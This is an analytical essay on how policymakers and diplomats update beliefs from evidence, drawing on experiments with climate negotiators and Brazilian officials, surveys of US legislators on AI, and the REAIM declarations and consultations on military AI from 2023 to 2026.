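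| Learning before committing | Vague wording that hides disagreement | Later texts become more precise, and governments cite new evidence for the change | The same phrases recur, and old disputes reopen when someone has to apply them |

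## Experiments and surveys with officials and negotiators

Researchers seldom get to test diplomats during a negotiation, because delegates are busy, speak for their governments, and few would want gaps in their knowledge recorded. At the 2015 United Nations climate conference in Paris, however, Bosetti, Weber and colleagues interviewed 217 policymakers from more than 100 countries, including eight heads of delegations. Their paper, *COP21 Climate Negotiators' Responses to Climate Model Forecasts*, describes how negotiators responded to scientific evidence on the subject they were negotiating.

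### Climate negotiators and climate forecasts

The interviewers first asked each participant to assume that every country kept the emission pledges it had made for the conference. Participants then estimated the probability that the world in 2100 would be less than 2°C, 2 to 3°C, 3 to 4°C or more than 4°C warmer than before industrialisation. Next, the interviewers described a scenario in which emissions stayed roughly constant after 2030, and showed the warming that 30 climate models projected for it. The models came from the latest report of the IPCC, the UN body that assesses climate science. Participants then estimated the four probabilities again for this scenario.

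About 61% of them moved their answers part of the way towards the models' forecasts, 19% adopted the forecasts almost exactly, and 18% left all four probabilities unchanged. Bosetti and colleagues also calculated the distance between each person's answers and the forecasts, where zero means that the two are identical. Seeing the forecasts reduced the average distance by only about a fifth, from 0.41 to 0.32.

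Negotiators at the conference moved their answers toward the forecasts less than the other policymakers did. The paper says that more than half of the participants were negotiators, but its own table lists 104 of 217. Both groups started from similar beliefs, but the negotiators' second answers were about two or three percentage points further from the forecasts than the others' in each temperature range. This figure is approximate partly because only 18% of participants gave four probabilities that added up to 100%, so the researchers had to rescale the rest. The gap is small, but it counts against the idea that negotiators are especially receptive to evidence.

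The following May, Bosetti and colleagues repeated the experiment with European MBA students who were playing national delegates in a two-day simulation of climate talks. The students (140 according to the main text, 113 according to the methods section) had prepared for months and started with much the same beliefs as the policymakers. A quarter of the students adopted the forecasts almost exactly, and overall they were more likely than the policymakers to move towards the forecasts. The paper does not report whether the students learned anything from the simulation itself, which resembles negotiating a declaration more closely than the experiment does.

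Bosetti and colleagues suggest three reasons for the policymakers' caution, one of which is that policymakers may have trusted their first answers more. Their median confidence was 5 on a seven-point scale, against 4 for the students, and among policymakers who were not negotiators, the confident ones stayed further from the forecasts. But negotiators were no more confident than the other policymakers, and unsure negotiators stayed about as far from the forecasts as confident ones. Confidence may therefore explain the difference between policymakers and students, but not why negotiators moved less than other policymakers.

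Negotiators may also have hesitated to give an interviewer a number that differed from their country's position. This would explain why even unsure negotiators kept close to their first answers. If so, the interviews measured what negotiators were willing to say, which may not be what they thought. But negotiators from emerging economies, the largest emitters and countries vulnerable to climate change presumably had positions to defend too, and their answers stayed no further from the forecasts than those of other policymakers from the same groups of countries.

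Finally, some participants may have answered a different question. The interviewers asked them to take future emissions as given, but a delegate who had just spent days discussing whether countries would keep their pledges may have found that hard. Such a delegate could accept every climate model and still give probabilities that differed from the forecasts. The experiment cannot separate the three explanations, and only the first involves being closed to evidence. A similar problem would arise with AI. If an official reads that a model can help with cyberattacks but does not change their estimate of the risk, they may be thinking about whether criminals will ever get access to it.

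The interviewers also varied the chart. A third of the participants saw a box that covered 90% of the models' projections, with a line for the average. Another third also saw a dot for each model outside the box, and the rest saw a dot for every model. Policymakers who saw every model were more likely to move towards the forecasts, except in their estimates for warming above 4°C. They rated the chart no more credible than the others, and the choice of chart made no difference among the students. The advantage is also not statistically significant on other measures, such as the overall distance. Hosts of an AI summit could easily show delegates the result for each model tested instead of a range, but the benefit would probably be small.

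### How much weight officials give to evidence

Other researchers describe changes in belief with a single number, the weight that a person gives to new evidence. It is the change in the person's belief divided by the change that would have taken them all the way to the evidence:

weight on new evidence = (revised belief − prior belief) / (evidence − prior belief)

A prior belief is what the person thought beforehand. Suppose Dana Vesk, the invented diplomat, thinks a known trick gets past the safeguards of 20% of AI models. Her country's cybersecurity agency reports that the trick worked on 60% of the models it tested, and she raises her estimate to 32%. She has moved 12 of the 40 points between her prior and the agency's figure, so her weight is 0.3. It would be 0 if she had ignored the report and 1 if she had adopted the agency's figure. People who overshoot the evidence have a weight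 above 1, and people who move away from it have a negative weight.

The correct weight is usually less than 1. Under Bayes' rule, the standard account of how a rational person revises beliefs, it depends on how uncertain the prior and the evidence are. If both uncertainties follow a bell curve, the correct weight is the variance of the prior divided by the sum of the two variances. If Vesk's guess and the agency's figure each have a standard deviation of 10 points, she should give the report a weight of 100/(100 + 100), or 0.5. If the agency tested only a few models and its figure has a standard deviation of 20 points, the correct weight falls to 100/(100 + 400), or 0.2. Vesk's 0.3 is too low in the first case and too high in the second. We therefore need to know how sure an official was beforehand, and how good the evidence was, before we can take a low weight as a sign of stubbornness.

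In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) measured how much weight 764 Brazilian municipal officials, almost half of them mayors, gave to research evidence. Each official estimated on a tablet how much an early childhood programme would raise children's test scores in their own municipality. Most of them then saw the result of a real study from Jamaica, Colombia, Michigan or the United States as a whole, and estimated again. They gave the evidence an average weight of about a third. The weight fell from 0.37 for the first study they saw to 0.26 for the second, which is sensible because they knew more by then.

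Officials varied widely around the average. About 43% had a weight between 0 and 1, 28% did not change their estimates at all, 13% overshot the evidence, and 15% moved in the wrong direction. Some of this variation is probably due to rounding, because the tablet accepted answers only in fairly large steps. The formula also gives strange results when someone's prior is already close to the evidence. If Vesk had started at 58% and moved to 61%, her weight would be 1.5, even though her estimate rose by only three points.

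Hjort and colleagues measured how much officials wanted research findings by giving them 100 tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States and letting them trade some for the result of a study. The officials offered 45 tickets on average, worth roughly $36, and 99% offered at least one. Officials whose municipalities had already run early childhood programmes offered more than the others. This kind of selection effect also makes declarations hard to evaluate.

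### Good news and uncertain results

In Paris and Brazil, people gave evidence less weight than their prior beliefs, which may have been reasonable. Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, looked for clearer mistakes. They surveyed 400 people, mainly at workshops and offices of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. Only 21% were policymakers, and the rest were researchers or practitioners such as aid agency staff, so the main results are for the whole group.

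Participants estimated how much a programme, such as cash payments to poor families, would raise school enrolment. They spread probability over a range of possible effects, which showed both what they expected and how certain they were. They then saw invented results that were, at random, better or worse than their own estimate. Some results came with a narrow confidence interval, which signals a precise estimate, some with a wide one, and some with none.

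Good news had more influence than bad news, raising the average weight by 0.17, although the effect was smaller and not statistically significant among people whose weights fell between 0 and 1. Participants also paid too little attention to the confidence intervals, but the evidence for this is weaker and depends on the analysis. Vivalt and Coville simulated how both mistakes would affect a typical person who saw six new studies. That person would expect the programme to raise enrolment by 4.5 percentage points, compared with 4.1 for a perfectly Bayesian reader, and would be too confident in that estimate.

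The same people took uncertainty into account when they had to spend money. Vivalt and Coville asked them to divide a small amount of real funding between cash transfers, school meals and further research, and promised to carry out one person's choice. Participants who saw wide confidence intervals for cash transfers allocated 8.4 percentage points less of the money to the transfers and 5.7 points more to research. Perhaps people think harder about precision when a decision depends on it. If so, delegates drafting a text with no budget may read evidence less carefully than officials who later have to decide how to spend money.

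Hjort and colleagues found no preference for good news among the Brazilian officials. The officials gave large studies more weight than small ones, but the difference was too small. The Colombian study had about 11 times as many participants as the Jamaican one and should have counted for about 11 times as much relative to the officials' prior beliefs, but it counted for 1.8 times as much. The findings on good news may differ because the Brazilian officials saw real studies and the other group saw invented ones, or because the two groups do different jobs.

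For AI risk, good news would presumably be evidence that a danger is smaller than officials feared, so if the bias carried over, officials would give too little weight to warnings. Neither study tested this, and wanting a school programme to work is quite different from wanting a technology to be safe. Two other results from Vivalt and Coville seem more likely to apply to AI. Policymakers were more confident in their estimates than researchers were, even though they reported knowing less about the programmes. People also took better account of a result's precision when they saw the sample size instead of a confidence interval, so a briefing for delegates should probably include the number of models tested.

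### From a briefing to a policy

In late 2016, Hjort and colleagues used a Brazilian convention for newly elected mayors to test whether new information changes policy. They randomly selected 881 of 1,818 attending mayors and invited them to a 45-minute session about letters reminding people to pay their taxes. The presenter described studies in which such letters had raised payments, and the mayors left with a short printed summary. Between 15 and 24 months later, surveyors phoned the municipalities to ask whether they sent reminders, without knowing which mayors had been invited.

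About 32% of the municipalities in the comparison group did. Attending the session raised this figure by about 10 percentage points. Because only 38% of the invited mayors attended, the invitation itself raised it by about four points. The 10-point estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 5.3 points, and is at the edge of statistical significance.

Tax officials in the invited municipalities also ended up with more accurate beliefs about how well the letters work, although the invitations had gone to their mayors. The information had evidently spread from one person to the department that would use it, perhaps with the help of the printed summary. What a diplomat learns is most likely to get lost at this step, and the Brazilian result suggests that a good document can help prevent that.

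The result does not prove that evidence changed the policy. Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that some mayors may only have learned that reminder letters exist, and that a plain recommendation might have worked as well. The policy was also very easy to adopt, because letters are cheap and uncontroversial, and a Brazilian mayor can order them without anyone's approval. An agency that can test frontier AI models is expensive and needs rare specialists, and a diplomat who hears about the idea at a summit cannot set one up. The experiment shows that a short briefing can change what governments do under favourable conditions, but few of those conditions hold for AI declarations.

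### Getting legislators' attention

Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, tested what makes US state legislators interested enough to look at evidence about AI. In late 2021, they worked with a non-partisan AI think tank to email all of the roughly 7,300 legislators an invitation to a webinar on AI. Some emails gave only basic information about the think tank. Others gave expert information with a fact sheet, and others told a story, such as that of Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of faulty facial recognition.

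Compared with the basic email, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories raised it by 34%. These are relative increases, not the percentage of legislators who responded. Legislators counted as engaged if they clicked on a link, or signed up for or attended the webinar. Emails about ethics worked as well as emails about the economy. Clicking on a link is at most a sign of issue awareness, and a legislator who opened the story about Williams may have learned nothing about how facial recognition fails.

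Schiff and Schiff found more engagement in states with little experience of AI policy, but also in legislatures with more staff and resources, so the legislators who most needed the information were often the hardest to reach. The same may be true of small diplomatic missions. The experiment also suggests that stories matter as well as facts. Declarations contain few stories, so legislators will probably become interested, if at all, through the speeches and press coverage around a summit.

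### What officials say about AI in surveys

Surveys show what officials think at a given time, but they can show what a declaration taught them only if the same questions are asked before and after it. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reports answers from 524 officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023. Support for regulating AI rose from 56% in 2022 to 74% in 2023, and 52% of the officials felt inadequately informed. The paper identifies only one earlier survey of US policymakers on AI, in which 690 local officials answered questions about uses such as self-driving vehicles and autonomous surgery.

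Town and county officials do not negotiate international declarations, so this rise of 18 percentage points had some other cause, most obviously the release of ChatGPT. Diplomats' views probably changed in a similar way over the same months, whatever they were negotiating.

For *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff surveyed state legislators between December 2021 and early 2022. Only 129 of the 7,355 they contacted (about 2%) took part, and those who did may have been unusually interested in AI. Nearly all of them (96%) supported managing AI carefully, but that position implies no specific policy. More usefully, 65% thought it better to start regulating immediately than to wait, and 73%, given a choice between the two, called the social and ethical risks a major concern rather than something that would not be too hard to deal with.

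Democrats and Republicans agreed that there was a problem but disagreed about what to do. About 67% of Democrats preferred formal regulation to softer oversight, compared with 38% of Republicans. Republicans were also 31 percentage points less likely to support building government expertise in AI, the kind of institutional capacity that several declarations call for.

Jacobson and colleagues also asked the legislators whom they should listen to on AI policy, giving them a list of seven sources that included international bodies such as the United Nations and the European Union. Democrats ranked those bodies significantly higher than Republicans did. An international declaration may therefore impress some politicians and put others off, at least in the United States. The two parties were, however, about equally willing to consult academics on specific questions about ethics or security.

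The researchers then followed several state bills and found that legislators who broadly agreed often disagreed about the details. In 2019, Illinois passed a law with support from both parties that required employers to tell job applicants when AI would assess their video interviews. Two years later, some Republicans voted against an amendment that required certain employers to report the race of the people they interviewed and hired. Both measures addressed much the same worry about the same technology. Asking the legislators only whether AI in hiring was a concern would not have predicted how they voted.

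Researchers have rarely surveyed diplomats, and the surveys that exist tend to cover AI as a tool. Mamakou, Markantoni and Kargas (2026), in *Leveraging AI in Diplomacy*, asked 39 diplomats how they saw AI in their work, what stood in the way of using it and what training they needed. These answers reveal little about what diplomats believe about AI's risks, since someone who uses AI every day to draft cables may know nothing about how it could fail in a weapon or a power grid. The Geneva Graduate Institute (2026) asked about catastrophic risk, but it surveyed experts rather than officials. The experts named lack of technical knowledge, low political priority, missing legal authority and conflicting interests among the main barriers to international cooperation, and informing officials better would remove only the first.

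A much larger survey, by the consultancy Penta Group, covered 2,060 US federal policymakers and senior staff. Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* reports that 27% said AI informs their perspective on a topic, up from 17% in 2025, and that six in ten used it at least once a day. The survey doesn't measure what they believe about AI's risks either, but it affects how researchers should study the effect of declarations, because an official with a new draft may now ask a chatbot what it means before calling a specialist. If the official's knowledge improves, the declaration may have prompted the question, but a researcher would also want to know where the answer came from and whether it was right.

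### An audience before and after an argument about AI risk

The most direct before-and-after evidence on beliefs about AI risk comes from the public. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard book event in March 2026. Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes on why advanced AI could cause human extinction. Kestin, a physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments before the audience asked questions.

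Of about 180 people who attended, 89 completed both surveys. They estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, but the average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 people gave the same answer both times.

People who had known little about the subject changed their estimates most. Of the 15 who had heard a little about it, 60% raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered them. Newcomers also gained the most confidence in their answers. Many diplomats who handle AI are newcomers too, so a summit might change their beliefs about risk quickly. However, Ulbert and colleagues could not confirm this pattern in treaty negotiations, and diplomats, unlike the Harvard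 audience, act under instructions.

Kestin and Soares asked no factual questions, so their survey cannot distinguish learning from socialisation. Before the event, the audience's median estimate was already about ten times the 5% that AI researchers gave in answer to a similar question in 2023, and it rose further afterwards. The audience's estimate could still be correct, since AI has advanced a great deal since 2023 and the Harvard question assumed that nobody would restrain the companies. But the survey shows only that beliefs changed, and one of its authors was the speaker whose argument it tested.

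### Testing delegates at an AI declaration

Preprint archives do not appear to contain a study that tested what delegates understood before and after they negotiated an AI declaration. A host may have run one privately or published it elsewhere. Some governments have described what they learned at regional consultations on military AI, but these are self-reports rather than tests.

The existing experiments are a poor substitute for studying actual negotiations because hardly any participants had to argue. The officials in Brazil and most of the workshop participants read a result that nobody in the room disputed, then gave a non-binding answer. Even in Paris, the negotiators saw the forecasts in a private interview. In a negotiation, delegates hear much of the evidence from people with a stake in the outcome. They may learn less from it than from a briefing if they discount it, or more if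 they have to respond to it.

A summit host could copy the Brazilian design fairly easily by offering an optional technical briefing to half of the delegations, chosen at random. Organisers of training courses could also ask participants ten factual questions on the first and last days, which would take a few minutes. In December 2025, for example, the Dutch institute Clingendael ran a four-day online course for officials from Southeast Asia (*ASEAN officials and diplomats deepen regional cooperation on AI diplomacy*, 2026). Both designs would test the effect of briefings but not the effect of negotiating.

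The host of a declaration could estimate what officials learn from preparing a national position by staggering the release of the zero draft. The host would send the draft to a randomly chosen half of the invited governments, and to the other half three weeks later. Just before the second group received it, a researcher would ask the officials responsible for the declaration in both groups the same questions about the technology and its risks. The difference between the groups' answers would be the estimate. Governments would probably object to having less time than others, unless the host gave everyone the same number of days to reply.

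To measure the effect of the talks themselves, the researcher would have to compare delegates with similar colleagues who stayed at home, and the samples would be small. Suppose 30 delegates and 30 colleagues estimate the same risk before and after the summit, and individual changes have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. If negotiating raised estimates by six points, about the average change at Harvard, the study would fail to detect it roughly two times in three. Researchers would need to ask the same questions at several summits and combine the answers. They would also need to ask again a few months later and check separately whether the delegates' governments had acted differently.

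## Declarations on military AI, 2023 to 2026

The REAIM summits on military AI have produced three declarations: the Call to Action (The Hague, 2023), the Blueprint for Action (Seoul, 2024) and Pathways to Action (A Coruña, Spain, 2026). They probably offer more evidence about learning among policymakers than any other series of AI declarations. Before the second and third summits, the hosts consulted officials in every region, and in 2025 they asked states what difference the earlier texts had made.

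The idea for the first summit came from the Dutch parliament, so in this case domestic politics led to the declaration rather than the reverse. DutchNews' *Dutch, US sign call to action over responsible use of AI* (2023) traces the idea to a 2021 motion in which legislators called on their government to work towards a treaty on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human input. The summit also covered other military uses of AI, including intelligence analysis, logistics and software that advises commanders.

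### Three texts in three years

In the 25-point REAIM Call to Action, the signatories acknowledge that they "do not and cannot fully comprehend" what military AI will lead to, and they see a need for "myth busting" and better knowledge of its benefits, risks and limits. They invite states to run training courses, exchange lessons and write national strategies. Few declarations make it so clear that officials are supposed to learn something, so REAIM is a fair test of whether they do.

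The Blueprint contains more principles. *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024), from South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists compliance with international law, human responsibility, reliability, appropriate human involvement and explainability. The Seoul summit also included some direct teaching, with a session in which experts from industry and academia covered what policymakers should understand about AI, and demonstrations of military products by Korean companies in the hotel lobby. The ministry says the companies were there partly to promote their technology, so some of the teaching had a commercial purpose.

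The REAIM Pathways to Action is far more specific. It recommends that armed forces train personnel on a system before they use it in operations, keep audit trails, report incidents, and test systems for each intended use. It also recommends that each government have a national focal point, such as a chief responsible AI officer, and raises the possibility that artificial general intelligence or superintelligence could outpace the methods for checking that systems are reliable.

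The text has become more precise, as we would expect if governments were learning before committing themselves to more. But it is still voluntary, and in some of its most specific passages governments are only to "consider" or "encourage" something. Fewer governments accepted it, so the hosts may have written a more detailed text for those that already agreed with them.

The hosts also left out much of the advice they received. A Global Commission of experts set up by the Netherlands made five core recommendations in September 2025. Pathways includes only two of them, according to *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a Singaporean school of international studies. The signatories did not take up a binding agreement on human control over nuclear weapons, a permanent forum for dialogue, or a network of experts to spread knowledge. RSIS thinks states were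 wary of what new bodies would cost. The omission of the forum and the network matters most for learning, because they would have given officials somewhere to take their questions between summits.

### Who endorsed the texts

Published counts of endorsers differ, partly because governments kept signing after the summits. For The Hague, DutchNews reported 60 countries, while Afina's *The Global Kaleidoscope of Military AI Governance*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute UNIDIR, gives more than 50. Courthouse News reported that another twenty countries had attended without signing, for reasons that were unclear at the time. For Seoul, the South Korean ministry counted 61 endorsers, and TRT World's *AI use in military gets endorsement from US, 59 others* reported that roughly 30 countries did not back the text.

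The number of endorsers of the A Coruña declaration rose after the summit. Horowitz and Kahn, in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, counted 35 a week after the summit, and RSIS counted 40 on 26 February. The undated list on the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' page *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) has 45 names. The usual figure of 35 is therefore out of date, but it is the right one to compare with the 61 endorsers at the close of the Seoul summit.

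| Summit | States attending | Endorsers | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | About 80 | 50 to 60 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Seoul, 2024 | More than 90 | 61 | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| A Coruña, 2026 | 85 | 35 at first, later 45 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

About two thirds of the 45 countries are European. Only four are African (Ghana, Kenya, Morocco and Senegal) and three are Latin American (Chile, Ecuador and Panama).

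Horowitz and Kahn attribute the fall mainly to politics between states. Governments unsure of their relationship with the Trump administration found it hard to sign principles that Washington might oppose, and both the United States and China sent much smaller delegations than in 2024. RSIS adds that the summit lost momentum when the hosts postponed it from 2025, and that by the time it took place the United States and Europe were in dispute over Greenland and technology regulation.

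The UN General Assembly took up military AI in 2024, and this may well have reduced support for REAIM somewhat. A number of states told UNIDIR in 2025 that they gave priority to the UN when money and staff were short. Some observers blame competition between the two processes, which RSIS calls misleading because the Netherlands and South Korea sponsored the UN resolutions as well. But a ministry with one official for the subject cannot attend everything, whoever the sponsor is.

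Whether a government endorsed these declarations had little to do with how well its officials understood AI. Many governments that endorsed a declaration in 2024 did not endorse one in 2026, and it is unlikely that they knew less about military AI by then.

The United States also launched its own text, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, at the summit in The Hague. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that REAIM absorb some of the capacity-building work "previously done" under the American declaration. If that work has indeed lapsed, officials in dozens of countries have lost a source of training because of a US election.

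### The consultations of 2024

South Korea and the Netherlands held five regional consultations in the first half of 2024. Participants met in Singapore in February, Istanbul in May, and Nairobi and Santiago in June, while the European and North American meeting took place online. Afina attended all five. The participants included state representatives, researchers, and staff from UN bodies, defence universities, think tanks and regional organisations.

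The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a mediation organisation, opened each of the four in-person meetings with a one-day forecasting exercise. Participants worked through specific situations, such as buying an AI surveillance system from abroad or making a military decision under great tension with little time. In Santiago, the exercises also covered law enforcement, since many armed forces in the region do police work.

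Only then did states present their national views. The organisers put six questions to them:

- What are the region's main challenges in using military AI responsibly?
- What helps or hinders cooperation within the region and beyond it?
- How does the region see the application of the laws of war to military AI, and what makes it difficult?
- How do states put responsible AI into practice, and which good practices can they share?
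- What should international discussions concentrate on?
- What should the next steps in governance be?

An official can hardly answer these questions without asking others in the government, so the consultations gave the officials responsible for the issue a reason to prepare as well as a day with specialists. Comparing the online meeting, which had no forecasting exercise, with the other meetings would tell us little about the exercise's effect, because the online meeting was for Europe and North America, where governments had more experts to begin with.

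The hosts learned what other governments wanted. Afina found broad agreement on compliance with international law, human accountability and the need for training, but disagreement about which risks matter most and what the talks should eventually produce. South Korea then used these findings in the Blueprint. This learning was diagnostic in Levy's sense, and it didn't require anyone to learn more about AI.

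### The consultations of 2025

Afina's *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* describes a second round of consultations, for which Spain joined the two earlier hosts. The meetings took place in Seoul, Geneva, Islamabad, Nairobi and New York between May and December 2025. *REAIM Regional Consultations Held in Asia-Pacific* (2025), from South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, reports that around 40 officials from the foreign and defence ministries of 12 countries attended the Seoul meeting, along with experts from industry and think tanks.

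The organisers asked states about their domestic policies and priorities, their experience of REAIM so far, and what they wanted from the next summit. In their answers on REAIM so far, which matter most here, states explained why they had or had not endorsed the earlier texts and how the texts and consultations had affected their region.

Each meeting also included a tabletop exercise, which states had asked for the year before. Participants played officials in an escalating conflict who had two months to buy three AI systems. These were a system for jamming enemy signals, a swarm of stealthy surveillance drones or vessels, and software to help commanders make decisions, including decisions to use force. UNIDIR supplied ten possible safeguards, such as regular legal reviews, full access to the supplier's training and test data, and an independent audit. Participants each voted for their top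 three safeguards for each system, then discussed the results.

The table shows the share of votes for regular legal reviews. If participants had voted at random, each safeguard would have received about 10%. The numbers of voters are estimates calculated from the percentages for the jamming system.

| Region | Voters (estimated) | Signal jamming | Surveillance swarm | Decision support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
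| Africa | 45 | 13.3% | 9.8% | 17.1% |
| Asia-Pacific | 32 | 14.7% | 6.5% | 17.9% |
| Europe and North America | 10 | 23.3% | 15.6% | 16.1% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 8 | 12.5% | 25.0% | 18.5% |
| West Asia and the Middle East | 22 | 3.0% | 10.6% | 17.6% |

For decision-support software, participants in every region gave legal reviews between 16% and 19% of their votes, but they disagreed widely about the other two systems. They seem to have recognised that software which helps to decide whom to attack raises legal questions wherever it is used. This is some evidence of understanding, though not of learning, because Afina reports only one round of votes, with no second vote to show whether the discussion changed anyone's mind. People from industry, academia and civil society also took part. Where only about eight people voted, one vote changes a safeguard's share by about four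 percentage points.

Some votes clearly reflected existing arrangements. In Islamabad, many participants wanted the buyer to take over all maintenance from the supplier, and almost nobody wanted outside audits. Several explained that government agencies do much of their region's research and development. Europeans and North Americans, who are more used to working with contractors, were open to audits and rarely asked for full control of maintenance.

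In the second part, participants had to review an incident in which an AI system worked as intended but had unintended consequences, and then one in which it malfunctioned. (The Geneva meeting ran out of time for this.) They worried that operators under time pressure would rely too much on the system, and asked for investigation units, clear liability for suppliers, and records of how commanders reached their decisions. Incident reporting, digital forensics and after-action reviews appear in Pathways a few months later. The hosts may have taken them from the exercise, but UNIDIR had chosen its ten safeguards to reflect ideas already in circulation, and digital forensics was one of them.

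### What states said the texts had changed

Several participants told UNIDIR that the Call to Action and the Blueprint had informed their governments' thinking and their work on national strategies. Some mentioned new guidelines on AI for their armed forces. Others said REAIM had informed their legal reviews of new weapons under Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions. A few said REAIM's regional meetings had also had an effect, by letting states compare experience and prompting further discussion at home.

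Participants in Nairobi made the strongest claim about the effect of the 2024 consultations. Many African strategies that address military AI, and efforts to write such strategies, emerged between 2024 and 2025, and the participants took this as proof that the consultations had raised awareness and prompted governments to act.

Afina also observes that states mostly named the same opportunities and risks as in 2024, but in more depth and with more nuance. She takes this as a sign that they understood the practical details better. She attended all ten meetings, so she is well placed to compare the two rounds. But she did not test officials' understanding, she knew which round she was hearing, and a country may have sent a better-informed official the second time.

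All of this is self-reported, and the setting encouraged favorable answers. Officials were telling the governments that run REAIM whether it had been useful, at meetings those governments had convened. UNIDIR facilitated the meetings and then reported on them in a study that South Korea and Spain funded. Afina gives complaints about REAIM more space than its reported effects, which makes it less likely that she wrote the study to please its funders. But she usually does not name the states, so outsiders cannot check a claim against the relevant strategy or legal review.

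We also don't know whether African governments that stayed away from the consultations wrote fewer strategies than those that attended. Without that comparison, a general trend towards adopting such strategies would explain the African ones equally well. A 2025 United Nations report notes that a growing number of states have adopted strategies for military AI, and Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, describe AI appearing on agendas inside and outside the UN that year. Officials were also watching armies use AI in Ukraine and Gaza.

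The dates are also weak evidence that REAIM influenced national strategies. The first Nairobi consultation took place in June 2024, and a strategy published later that year was probably already under way. UNIDIR published its own draft guidelines for writing such strategies in 2024, so a government could have had the institute's help without REAIM. Only three of the eight countries whose AI strategies came up at the 2025 meetings are African (Egypt, Ghana and Kenya), and some of the eight strategies are general ones that may merely apply to the military.

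The declarations probably informed some governments' strategies and legal reviews, because an official who has to write a military AI policy will look for agreed international language, and the Blueprint is an obvious place to find it. It is much harder to say whether, without the declarations, those governments would have had no strategy, or the same one a year later.

### Why governments did not endorse

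The same meetings produced good evidence that national positions shape endorsement. A number of states said that already having a policy or general position on AI was a key reason they could support the texts. States without one said that lacking it was an obstacle, and many thought they had to finish a pending strategy before they could endorse anything. Officials themselves were describing the selection effect, since in these cases the policy came before the endorsement.

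However, having a strategy did not guarantee endorsement. Of the eight countries whose strategies were mentioned, Ghana, Kenya and the Philippines are on Spain's list of endorsers, but Azerbaijan, Egypt, India, Kazakhstan and Viet Nam are not.

A government could also refuse to endorse the Blueprint because it held a firm position. Latin American and Caribbean states have campaigned against nuclear weapons for decades and have made their region a nuclear-weapon-free zone. A number of them objected to the Blueprint's reference to nuclear weapons because it might seem to legitimise them. Others in the region wanted more emphasis on preventing risks, or did not accept that making weapons more lethal could count as a "responsible" use of AI. Such specific objections suggest that these governments had read the text closely.

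Many other obstacles were administrative:

- A few states had commented on a draft of the Blueprint online, but a few others first saw the text at the summit.
- Approval at home could require several ministries and levels of clearance, for which the hosts had not left enough time.
- Some governments had no ministry with both the expertise and the formal responsibility for military AI.
- Hosts sometimes invited two ministries of the same government separately, which caused friction between them.
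- Officials had trouble with visas, or with working in English.

A delegation that first reads a declaration at the summit cannot prepare a position beforehand, and preparing one is probably the best opportunity to learn. Circulating the text earlier would help, but states warned that a host may be unable to reconcile too many comments.

The officials responsible for the issue also rotate, and many states said they found it hard to commit to anything without a way to preserve institutional memory. This is direct testimony that what officials learn from REAIM tends to leave with them. Participants asked for a permanent contact point and a process for passing knowledge on to newcomers. Pathways includes a national focal point, which should help if governments appoint one and ensure a proper handover whenever someone new takes the post.

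Many participants also felt that the summits had neglected defence officials. If so, much of the learning was done by foreign ministry officials rather than by the people who buy and use military AI.

Many states that had not endorsed the Blueprint kept attending the consultations, where their officials did the same exercises and heard the same experts as everyone else. Comparing endorsers with non-endorsers would therefore miss some of what officials learned from the consultations. Comparing governments that attended with those that did not would be better, although attendance has selection effects too.

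### Regional declarations on autonomous weapons

Some governments that were unenthusiastic about REAIM issued declarations of their own. A week after the summit in The Hague, Latin American and Caribbean states met in Costa Rica and called for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons in the Belén Communiqué. The Caribbean Community (CARICOM) issued a declaration with the same aim in September 2023, and West African states followed with the Freetown Communiqué in April 2024.

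Costa Rica, Trinidad and Tobago and Sierra Leone hosted these three conferences, but none of these countries is on Spain's list for Pathways. Their absence does not mean that they are uninterested in military AI. Costa Rica co-hosted REAIM's consultation in Santiago, and Sierra Leone signed the Paris text on frontier AI in November 2026.

The regional texts reached the UN quickly. In late 2023 the General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect views on autonomous weapons. *Overview of submissions to the United Nations Secretary-General pursuant to Resolution 78/241* (2024), by Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, counts 91 replies, 58 of them from states, groups of states or international organisations. The replies included conference outcome documents and submissions from CARICOM and the West African bloc ECOWAS.

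A small state can put its view on the record efficiently by relying on a text its region has already agreed, but its own officials may learn less as a result. Officials who write their own submission have to work out their position, whereas those who rely on CARICOM's can leave that work to whoever drafted the declaration. The 58 submissions are therefore better evidence of states' awareness of the issue than of their institutional capacity.

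The Freetown conference also makes the African evidence of REAIM's influence harder to interpret. It took place seven weeks before the first Nairobi consultation, so West African officials had two international meetings at which to consider military AI within two months. If their governments started work on a strategy soon afterwards, either meeting could have prompted it.

Support for REAIM and support for rules on autonomous weapons overlap only partly. In December 2024 the General Assembly voted 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, for a resolution that set up further talks on such weapons. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre lists Romania, Türkiye and Ukraine among the abstainers, and all three later endorsed Pathways. In November 2026, seven countries proposed starting negotiations on binding rules at a UN conference in Geneva. Of the seven, Austria, Belgium, Ireland and Panama had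 endorsed Pathways, but Brazil, Mexico and New Zealand had not.

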